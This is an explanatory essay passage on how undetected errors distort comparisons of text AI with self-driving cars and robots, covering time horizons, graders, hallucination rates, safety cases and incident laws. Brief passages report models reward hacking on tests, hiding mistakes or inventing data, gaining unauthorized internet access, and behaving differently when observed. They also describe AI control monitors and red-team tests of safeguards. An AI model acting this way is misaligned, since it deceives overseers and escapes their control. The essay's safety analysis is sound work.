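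The hard part may therefore become deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue this in *The proof is in the spec*, though they write for Runtime Verification, which has a commercial interest in the subject. They describe how the head of Claude Code at Anthropic used a model to translate some of the company's code into Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the remaining code is correct.

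Code can also pass its tests and still fail a fuller review. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents perform substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of automatically. A program may pass every test but be hard for other programmers to maintain, or break a feature that nobody tested. If an agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks and reviewers accept only half of those programs, its useful success rate is 30%.

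Models sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for this with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs. So test scores probably overstate text AI's lead in software, but hidden errors can't account for the whole lead.

### How automatic checks speed up progress

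Developers can also use an automatic check to train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, training typically works like this:

1. The model attempts the same problem several times.
2. A program checks each attempt, for example by running tests, and gives it 1 point if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for that problem.
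4. It adjusts the model to make attempts like the above-average ones more likely and attempts like the below-average ones less likely.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass. The average score is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. If all 16 fail, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one pass in 16 attempts, so it can improve even on problems it usually gets wrong.

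How well the training works depends on how accurate the checker is. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are right, and the checker accepts all of those and 30% of the wrong ones, roughly the share that students in Wen and colleagues' study accepted before RLHF. Out of 100 programs, it will reward 10 right ones and 27 wrong ones, so 73% of the rewards will go to wrong programs. If automatic tests accept only 1% of wrong programs, that figure falls to about 8%. The model can learn something useful in both cases, because right programs pass more often than wrong ones.

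The AI researcher Jason Wei argued in 2025 that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei calls this "verifier's law" and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. A sudoku puzzle, for example, may take a long time to solve but only moments to check. Training works best when people agree on what counts as a right answer and a computer can check many attempts quickly and consistently. It also helps if the check can show that one wrong answer is better than another.

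The results in mathematics and software fit Wei's argument but don't prove it, because both fields also have a lot of written material for models to learn from, and AI companies have good commercial reasons to work on software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* makes the narrower point that the tasks in AI benchmarks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning.

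Driving errors are much less useful for training, even though many are easy to see, because training depends more on easy, frequent checks than on how conspicuous errors are. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, or every 8,800 hours at 30 mph. Software that learned only from such crashes would learn very slowly, and people would get hurt. Developers can use simulated crashes and near misses instead, but a simulator is useful only to the extent that it resembles real roads.

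### METR's comparison of software and driving

METR measures AI agents' progress with a "time horizon". An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Agents are usually several times faster than a person on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

To estimate the horizon, METR tests an agent on more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve to the results that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The 50% is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

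In July 2025 METR compared AI time horizons in several fields. The horizons for software, mathematics and science questions ranged from about 50 minutes to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every 2 to 6 months. The horizon for Tesla's Full Self-Driving was doubling about every 20 months. A software horizon that doubles every 4 months would grow 32-fold in the time Tesla's takes to double.

METR had to use a different method for driving, because there was no set of driving tasks of different lengths. It took the average distance between disengagements from a website that combines surveys and data from tracking apps. It converted the distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways, and counted an hour without a disengagement as success on an hour-long task. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, with an average of m minutes between them, then:

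chance of driving t minutes without one = e^(−t/m)

This chance is 50% when t is m × ln 2, or about 0.69m. A car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements therefore has a 50% horizon of 69 minutes.

The driving trend is uncertain, partly because disengagement counts are a poor measure of errors. METR also notes that people may use the system only in conditions they know it can handle. If they try harder roads as the software improves, the data will understate its progress.

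Tesla is also a poor stand-in for the whole self-driving field. METR says that Waymo, which doesn't publish the data needed for this comparison, is probably far ahead. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, though METR finds the claim hard to interpret. If we take it at face value, 3,000 miles at 30 mph would be 100 hours, which gives a 50% horizon of about 69 hours. That is far longer than the software horizons METR found in 2025. So METR's comparison suggests that Tesla's system was improving more slowly than text AI, but it doesn't show that self-driving cars were less capable.

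The software figures are rough too. METR lacked measured human times for many benchmarks. For one set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated the human times by attempting 28 questions himself, 24 of which he got right. The benchmarks may also over-represent fields where people expected quick progress.

METR's newer software results are near the limit of what its tests can measure. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 20-month estimate for Tesla is from 2025, so it may not describe the current rate.

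### Average performance and worst cases

A 50% success rate is a meaningful score on a coding task because a programmer can run the tests, discard the failures and still save time. A self-driving car would be useless if it finished only half its trips without a serious mistake.

Text AI's time horizon shrinks quickly when it has to be more reliable. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI looked at METR's result for the best model at the time, which had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Its 80% horizon was only about 15 minutes. The odds of success had risen from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, while the task had become four times shorter. If this pattern continues:

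odds of success ≈ 50% horizon ÷ task length

| Required success rate | Odds of success | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 1 to 1 | 60 minutes |
| **80%** | 4 to 1 | 15 minutes |
| **99%** | 99 to 1 | 36 seconds |

The last row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same rate. If they double every four months, the 99% horizon would take a little over two years to reach the current 50% horizon. In that case, stricter standards would reduce text AI's lead but not eliminate it.

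Even a 99% chance of completing each trip without a serious mistake is far too low for a self-driving car. Someone who commutes both ways five days a week should expect a serious mistake about every ten weeks.

The 2022 forum post that contrasted average and worst-case performance includes a rough estimate of human drivers' reliability. US roads have about one death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one death per 10 billion decisions, or a success rate of 99.99999999%. By comparison, the best models for recognising handwritten digits, an easy task, get about 99.9% right.

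This comparison exaggerates the gap because it counts only drivers' fatal errors but all of the models' errors. Drivers make many mistakes that kill nobody, since other people get out of the way or the car stops in time. If one serious mistake in 10,000 is fatal, drivers make a serious mistake once in a million decisions, a success rate of 99.9999%. That is still far better than 99.9%, but the gap is 10,000 times smaller than in the original calculation. The figure of 100 decisions per mile is also a guess.

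The basic argument still explains a lot. An AI system can perform well on average long before anyone should trust it with a task in which rare errors kill people. Karpathy's account of working at Tesla to raise reliability from 90% to 99% to 99.9% and beyond supports this. The argument is weaker for household robots, which still struggle with many chores even though their mistakes are often harmless.

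### Moravec's paradox

Many tasks that people find easy are hard for machines, and the reverse is also true. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, he observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but lacked a one-year-old's ability to perceive things and move around (quoted in Gurevich and Blass, 2024, *On logic and generative AI*).

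Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have spent about a billion years getting better at sensing and moving, because those that did it badly tended to die. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec concluded that it seems hard to us only because we are not yet good at it. People also underestimate how difficult sensing and moving are, because they do both without thinking.

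That may be one reason forecasts for self-driving cars were so wrong. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) cites a 2016 prediction that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020, and lists the belief that "easy things are easy" among four common fallacies about AI.

But the paradox is a poor guide to which skills AI will master next. Mitchell listed holding a conversation among the things that are easy for people and hardest for machines, yet chatbots now do it fluently. Evolution can't easily explain why machines learned to talk before they learned to tidy a room, since people find both easy.

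METR's results for computer use are a useful test because the tasks involve seeing and pointing without a physical robot. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, people succeeded about 73% of the time in 2025, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. AI's time horizons for this kind of work were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning. Of the 550 failures that OSWorld examined, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often when the AI had a good plan.

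Weak perception and control are the more likely causes of this gap between software and computer use, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. Hidden errors can't explain it, because METR compared benchmark scores for both kinds of work. Expensive hardware and danger can't explain it either. However, AI was improving at computer use about as fast as at software and was only about two years behind, so a skill that is hard for AI may not stay hard for long.

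### The shortage of robot data

People had already put an enormous amount of text online before anyone thought of building language models, and it became their training material. No comparable collection exists for robots. A recipe that includes cracking an egg doesn't specify how hard to grip it, and a video of someone doing it doesn't record the force either.

Gurevich and Blass quote an estimate by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, of how much more information people get from their senses than language models get from text. A large language model might train on 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words) of about two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By age four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much.

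Bytes are a crude measure, since a child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in many of them and learns very little. But the same calculation shows why robot data are hard to collect. LeCun says a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through the model's text. To gather that many hours of experience in a year, a company would need 170,000 robots working eight hours a day, or fewer if they worked longer or learned partly in simulation.

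A shortage of data probably does more to explain why household robots lag behind text AI than why self-driving cars do. Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles, which at 30 mph would take about 9 million hours, more than 500 times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has been awake. But most of those hours were uneventful, so even a huge set of driving data may contain few examples of the situations that cause crashes.

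### Acting in real time

A chatbot can spend a minute on a difficult question, and the question won't change in the meantime. If a self-driving car's software took five seconds to decide what to do at 60 mph, the car would travel 440 feet in that time. This time pressure rules out some methods that make text AI more accurate, such as making many attempts and choosing the best. Driving software can simulate several options before the car acts, but only briefly, and it has to predict how other people will respond.

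Mistakes also affect what happens next. A robot that grips a cup badly may tilt it, which makes the next movement harder. Long coding tasks have a similar problem when one fix causes another bug, but a programmer can usually return to an earlier version.

A robot can fold laundry slowly, so the need for speed explains little about how well it does the task. If robots remain poor at slow, safe tasks like this, a shortage of data or the difficulty of handling soft objects is a more likely reason.

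### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair comparison would hold both kinds of system to the same success rate on tasks that are about equally hard for a trained person, with the same number of attempts and the same amount of human help. If a programmer may discard nine bad programs before using the tenth, a robot's first nine attempts shouldn't count as failures. The tasks in both tests would also need to be as varied as those in real use.

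Physical systems would still face extra difficulties, such as time pressure and worn-out parts. Testers could measure some of these by having the same control software do the same job in simulation and then on a real robot. A large drop in performance would suggest that the problem was the hardware or the differences between simulation and reality. If the software did badly in simulation too, it would probably lack some necessary skill.

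To find out how much of the apparent lead comes from hidden errors, testers would have to count errors twice. Ordinary users would report the ones they noticed, and auditors would then check every result against ground truth. Suppose a text system and a robot each do 100 tasks:

| | Errors users notice | Errors auditors find |
|---|---|---|
| **Text system** | 5 | 20 |
| **Robot** | 25 | 26 |
| **Text system's lead** | 20 | 6 |

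In this invented example, the text system appears to lead by 20 percentage points but really leads by 6, so missed errors account for 14 points, or 70% of the apparent lead. On coding tasks with thorough tests, users might notice 19 of the text system's 20 errors. Its apparent lead would then be 6 points, equal to its real lead.

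## What should capability claims and safety cases say about undetected errors?

Anyone who claims that an AI system is capable or safe should also estimate what share of its errors their checks would have caught. Comparing the system's answers with a list of correct answers is better than waiting for users to complain, but it can still miscount errors, because the list can be wrong and so can the person or program making the comparison.

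### Wrong answer keys and mistaken graders

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, usually with an answer key. If the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, a system that answers every question correctly will score 95%. Another system could score higher only by repeating some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because the key was in its training data.

Errors in an answer key distort results most for accurate systems. If a system answers 60% of questions correctly, this benchmark will put its error rate at about 43% instead of 40%, a small difference. If it answers 99% correctly, the benchmark will put its error rate at about 6% instead of 1%, because about 50 of the roughly 60 answers marked wrong will be right. Ahuja found that faulty keys can also be hard to spot.

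Many questions have no single right answer, so developers often use a language model to grade the responses. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, checked such a grader while testing how often two small models gave unsafe responses. One of the authors graded 200 responses without seeing the automatic grades. The published accuracy figures imply these counts:

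| | Human saw a failure | Human saw no failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader flagged the response** | 73 | 17 |
| **Grader passed the response** | 23 | 87 |

The grader missed 24% of the failures and wrongly flagged 16% of the acceptable responses. These mistakes nearly cancelled out, so its failure rate of 45% was close to the human's 48%. The grader disagreed with the human on one response in five, but someone who compared only the totals would have thought it almost perfect.

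The mistakes may not cancel out on other responses. In the main experiment, the grader flagged only about 7.5% of one model's responses. At the sample's false-alarm rate of 16%, it would have flagged more than that even if the model had never failed. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the sample's figures gives an impossible failure rate of about −15%. The grader's false-alarm rate must therefore be much lower on the full set than in the sample. To correct a benchmark score, a developer should measure the grader's mistakes on a random sample of the responses behind that score.

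### Why one run isn't enough

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single run may miss an error. Broadwater and Broadwater put 5,694 prompts to the model Qwen 2.5 7B five times each, then 150 times each in a separate run:

| | 5 runs | 150 runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Responses that failed** | 7.50% | 7.54% |
| **Prompts that failed at least once** | 771 | 1,554 |

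The average barely changed, but the number of prompts known to cause failures doubled. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of failing at least once in five runs and a 78% chance in 150 runs.

Some of the newly found failures may be the grader's mistakes. Of the prompts that had no failures in five runs, 16% failed at least once in the longer test. If the grader wrongly flagged one acceptable response in 1,000, 150 runs would produce at least one false alarm for 14% of perfectly safe prompts. More runs therefore need a more accurate grader, or a person to check the rare failures.

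Random testing also takes more tests to find the same number of failures. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to predict which prompts with no recorded failures were most likely to fail later. The tenth it ranked riskiest contained 25% of the prompts that later failed, so a tester with a small budget would find about two and a half times as many there as in a random tenth.

Repeated runs also help distinguish reliability from capability. Suppose one system always gets the same 60% of questions right, while another has a 60% chance on every question. Their average scores are the same, but if a tester asks each question five times, the first system will get 60% of the questions right all five times and the second only 8%. Ahuja's production standard dealt with this by requiring the same output on every run.

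### Guessing and admitting ignorance

A score should also come with the rate at which the system guesses when it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions. It takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. It calls this the hallucination rate. In autumn 2026, the rates for leading models were very different:

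| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI)** | 59% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic)** | 50% |
| **Gemini 4 Carbon (Google)** | 11% |
| **Gemini 4 Argon (Google)** | 4% |

When a model admits that it doesn't know, the user can see the gap and look elsewhere. A guess hides the same gap behind an ordinary-looking answer. Suppose two models each don't know the answers to 400 of 1,000 questions. One guesses on 59% of them and the other on 4%, all the guesses are wrong, and users notice a fifth of the wrong answers:

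| | Guesses on 59% | Guesses on 4% |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers users miss** | 189 | 13 |
| **Wrong answers users notice** | 47 | 3 |
| **Admissions of ignorance** | 164 | 384 |
| **Failures users see** | 211 | 387 |

The cautious model leaves its users with far fewer hidden errors, but they see it fail almost twice as often. A company that judged the two models by complaints could easily choose the wrong one.

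A low hallucination rate isn't enough by itself, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. In another of its listings, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. The firm's main index also takes account of accuracy. As Artificial Analysis explains, the index rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, so it equals the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Anyone who knows the index and the hallucination rate can therefore work out how often a model was right:

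share right = (index + hallucination rate) ÷ (1 + hallucination rate)

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 on the index, which implies it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, which implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Opus got more questions right, but about one in five of its answers was wrong, compared with one in 14 of Carbon's.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Under the index's scoring, guessing raises the expected score if the model is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. A benchmark with no penalty for wrong answers rewards guessing however unsure the model is.

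Developers' own figures need the same care. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, it changed the model's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% within hours, according to Fortune (2026). It also changed the predecessor's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. The revision lowered the new model's rate from about a third of the old one's to about a fifth. Readers can't judge such a revision unless the developer publishes what it changed. These rates also can't be compared with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which comes from a different test and a later model.

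### What a safety case has to prove

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case applies to a system in a given context, so a chatbot that is safe enough for film recommendations may need a new one before doctors use it.

Suppose a developer makes this case:

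| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | The system makes fewer than one severe error per million uses |
| **Evidence** | Nobody reported a severe error in ten million uses |
| **Argument** | If severe errors were more common than that, someone would almost certainly have reported one |

The evidence may be perfectly true, but the argument depends on how many severe errors people would report. By the rule of three, corrected for missed errors:

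upper bound on e ≈ 3 ÷ (10,000,000 × d)

This is below one in a million only if d is at least 30%. So the claim holds at 95% confidence only if at least 30% of severe errors would have led to a report:

| Share of severe errors reported (d) | Upper bound per million uses |
|---|---|
| **100%** | 0.3 |
| **30%** | 1 |
| **21%** | 1.4 |
| **5%** | 6 |

A reporting rate of 30% may be harder to reach than it sounds, because a report requires several steps. If users notice 60% of severe errors, trace 70% of those to the system and report half of the ones they trace, d is only 21%. The developer would then need about 14 million uses without a report, up from ten million at 30%.

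The developer should therefore add a second claim, that d is at least 30%, and give evidence for it.

### Safety cases for driverless cars

Engineers already use safety cases in nuclear power and aviation, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains. For driverless cars, the main standard is UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories. It describes what a company's safety case should cover but doesn't set a maximum crash rate.

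UL 4600 also asks for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that could show a particular claim to be false. For example, a company that claims its cars give cyclists enough room could count how often a car passes too close. The company can then discover that it was wrong without waiting for a crash.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes Waymo's approach. The safety case's main claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and it covers hazards from the cars' equipment, their driving and the company's day-to-day operations. Waymo predicts how safe the cars will be before launching them, then compares the predictions with what happens on the road.

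Waymo would probably find out quickly if it were wrong about serious crashes. Even if the car's sensors failed, an injured person, another driver or the police could report the crash. Waymo would be slower to learn about errors that cause no collision, such as blocking an ambulance. A good indicator would be the number of minutes its cars block emergency vehicles per million miles.

### Safety cases for language models

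*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to argue that an advanced AI won't cause a catastrophe. A developer can argue, for example, that the system isn't capable of causing one, or that control measures would stop it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has helped develop outline safety cases of both kinds.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case in which the developer breaks a serious cyberattack into the tasks it would require, then tests whether the model can help with them. If the model fails the tests, the developer argues that it isn't dangerous. But the testers may not have found the right way to get the model to succeed. If attackers found it later, they would have good reason to keep it secret, so the developer might never learn of the mistake.

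*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) instead allows that a model may try to misbehave. A team of testers tries to get misbehaviour past the safeguards in a test environment and counts how often the safeguards catch it. This amounts to measuring d with planted errors. The result is useful only if the real model is no better at avoiding detection than the testers' version.

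OpenAI has also moved towards safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation would be hard. OpenAI's fullest account of its safeguards since then is *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

An OpenAI model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, restricts what it can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what it does. If one protection fails, another should prevent the harm or alert someone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the monitoring covers most internal and external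 uses, including all internal uses in which the model has tools.

OpenAI would therefore learn that it was wrong mainly through its own monitors. These worked fairly well on 20 September 2026, when a research model gained limited, unauthorized internet access. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI now stops such jobs automatically when it detects internet access, and it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Both measures limit the harm only after a monitor or a person notices the problem.

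Other problems took longer to find. On 16 September, OpenAI published reports on six cases, some of which involved models that hid mistakes or invented data. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company had observed the behaviour in the previous six months, but *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest incident to the previous October. If both dates are right, OpenAI took at least four months to notice that incident.

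Tests before deployment also miss failures. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after staff use revealed failures that its tests had missed. It then turned the incidents into new tests.

OpenAI checks its monitors using recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of internal use, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Recorded incidents probably overstate how well the monitors work, because someone has already caught each incident. The audits are more informative, since they can reveal misbehaviour that no monitor flagged.

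The biggest difference from driving is that if a language model misbehaves during training, the developer may be the only one in a position to find out. Outside assessors can help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring.

### Looking for errors that nobody reported

The developer in the earlier example needs evidence that people would report at least 30% of severe errors. It could get this by planting errors and counting the reports. If people reported 40 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for d would run from about 30% to 50%, which just meets the requirement. The developer would be slightly less than 95% confident in the overall claim, because either estimate could be wrong.

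A test that plants errors can't ethically put a wrong dose in a real patient's record, so it would have to use a simulation, in which people may be more alert than usual. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, as Litvak's first set was. One way to make them more realistic is to copy real errors that took a long time to surface.

Random expert audits avoid this problem because the experts look for real errors, whether or not anyone has complained. These audits work well for common errors. If 1% of outputs are wrong, an audit of 2,000 should include about 20 errors. But experts miss some errors too, and may miss more if they see the AI's answer before forming their own view.

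Audits are much less useful for very rare errors. To show that fewer than one use in a million leads to a severe error, experts would have to check three million random outputs perfectly and find none. At $5 per check, this would cost $15 million.

The developer can reduce the cost if it knows where severe errors could happen. Suppose only 1% of uses involve decisions that could seriously hurt someone. One severe error per million uses overall is then one per 10,000 risky uses, so experts would have to check only 30,000 of those, for $150,000. This works only if the other 99% are harmless, so the developer should still audit some of them, especially as people find new uses for the system.

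Some errors become clear only later. A hospital could take a random sample of notes that an AI scribe wrote and compare them six months later with test results, prescriptions and return visits. If doctors had caught 12 errors in those notes before signing them, and the follow-up brought the known total to 40, the doctors had caught at most 30%, since the follow-up may miss errors too. A patient may also get worse for reasons unrelated to the note, and the developer may have replaced the model before the six months are up.

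Following up long after an agent has acted also requires good records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) found that existing incident databases rely largely on public information, which usually leaves out an agent's reasoning and browsing history. Without these, investigators may know that an agent made an unauthorised purchase but not whether it misunderstood the user or followed instructions hidden on a web page. The paper recommends that developers keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. The logs can contain private conversations, so developers also need rules on who may read them.

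### Laws that require incident reports

California and New York have passed laws requiring some incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers of advanced AI 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

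These laws cover only incidents that someone recognises. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that automated monitors, employees or users can flag an incident under OpenAI's framework for complying with the California and EU rules. The laws are also meant for serious dangers, such as a developer losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. A wrong date in a news summary wouldn't count, and a wrong dose in a clinical note probably wouldn't either.

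OpenAI's voluntary process is broader in one respect. Fried and Sabin report that any employee can flag a suspected case and that the company aims to publish straightforward ones within six business days. OpenAI also searches for cases itself. But the company ultimately decides what to publish.

A duty to report can make careful developers look worse than careless ones. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents. One monitors its models closely and notices eight, while the other notices one. If both obey the law and report everything they notice, the careful developer appears to have eight times as many problems. Regulators could reduce this distortion by also requiring developers to publish how much of their models' use they monitor and what share of incidents planted as tests their monitors catch.

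Crash reporting has a similar weakness, but outsiders partly make up for it because companies must also report crashes they learn of from lawsuits or the news. Outsiders could do the same for language models only if they could trace the harm to the model and had somewhere to report it.

### If detection falls as models improve

A better model may make errors that are harder to find, because the obvious ones disappear first. Users may also check less once they have come to trust it. Suppose a new version halves the error rate from 2% to 1%, while d falls from 40% to 10%:

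| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| **Error rate (e)** | 2% | 1% |
| **Observed error rate (e × d)** | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| **Hidden errors (e × (1 − d))** | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The new version's observed error rate is an eighth of the old one's, but its total error rate falls only by half, and its hidden error rate by just a quarter. If people also use it twice as much, the number of hidden errors will rise by half.

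A system may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is observing it, so errors may be rarer in tests and audits than in ordinary use.

A value of d measured on last year's model is therefore a poor basis for this year's safety case. The developer should measure d again for each major release, using new planted errors based on the mistakes that the latest audits found. Until it has the new figure, it could limit the model to uses where the safety case would hold even if d were much lower. In the example of ten million uses, a fall in d from 40% to 10% would raise the upper bound from 0.75 to 3 severe errors per million, and the developer would need 30 million uses without a report to support its original claim.
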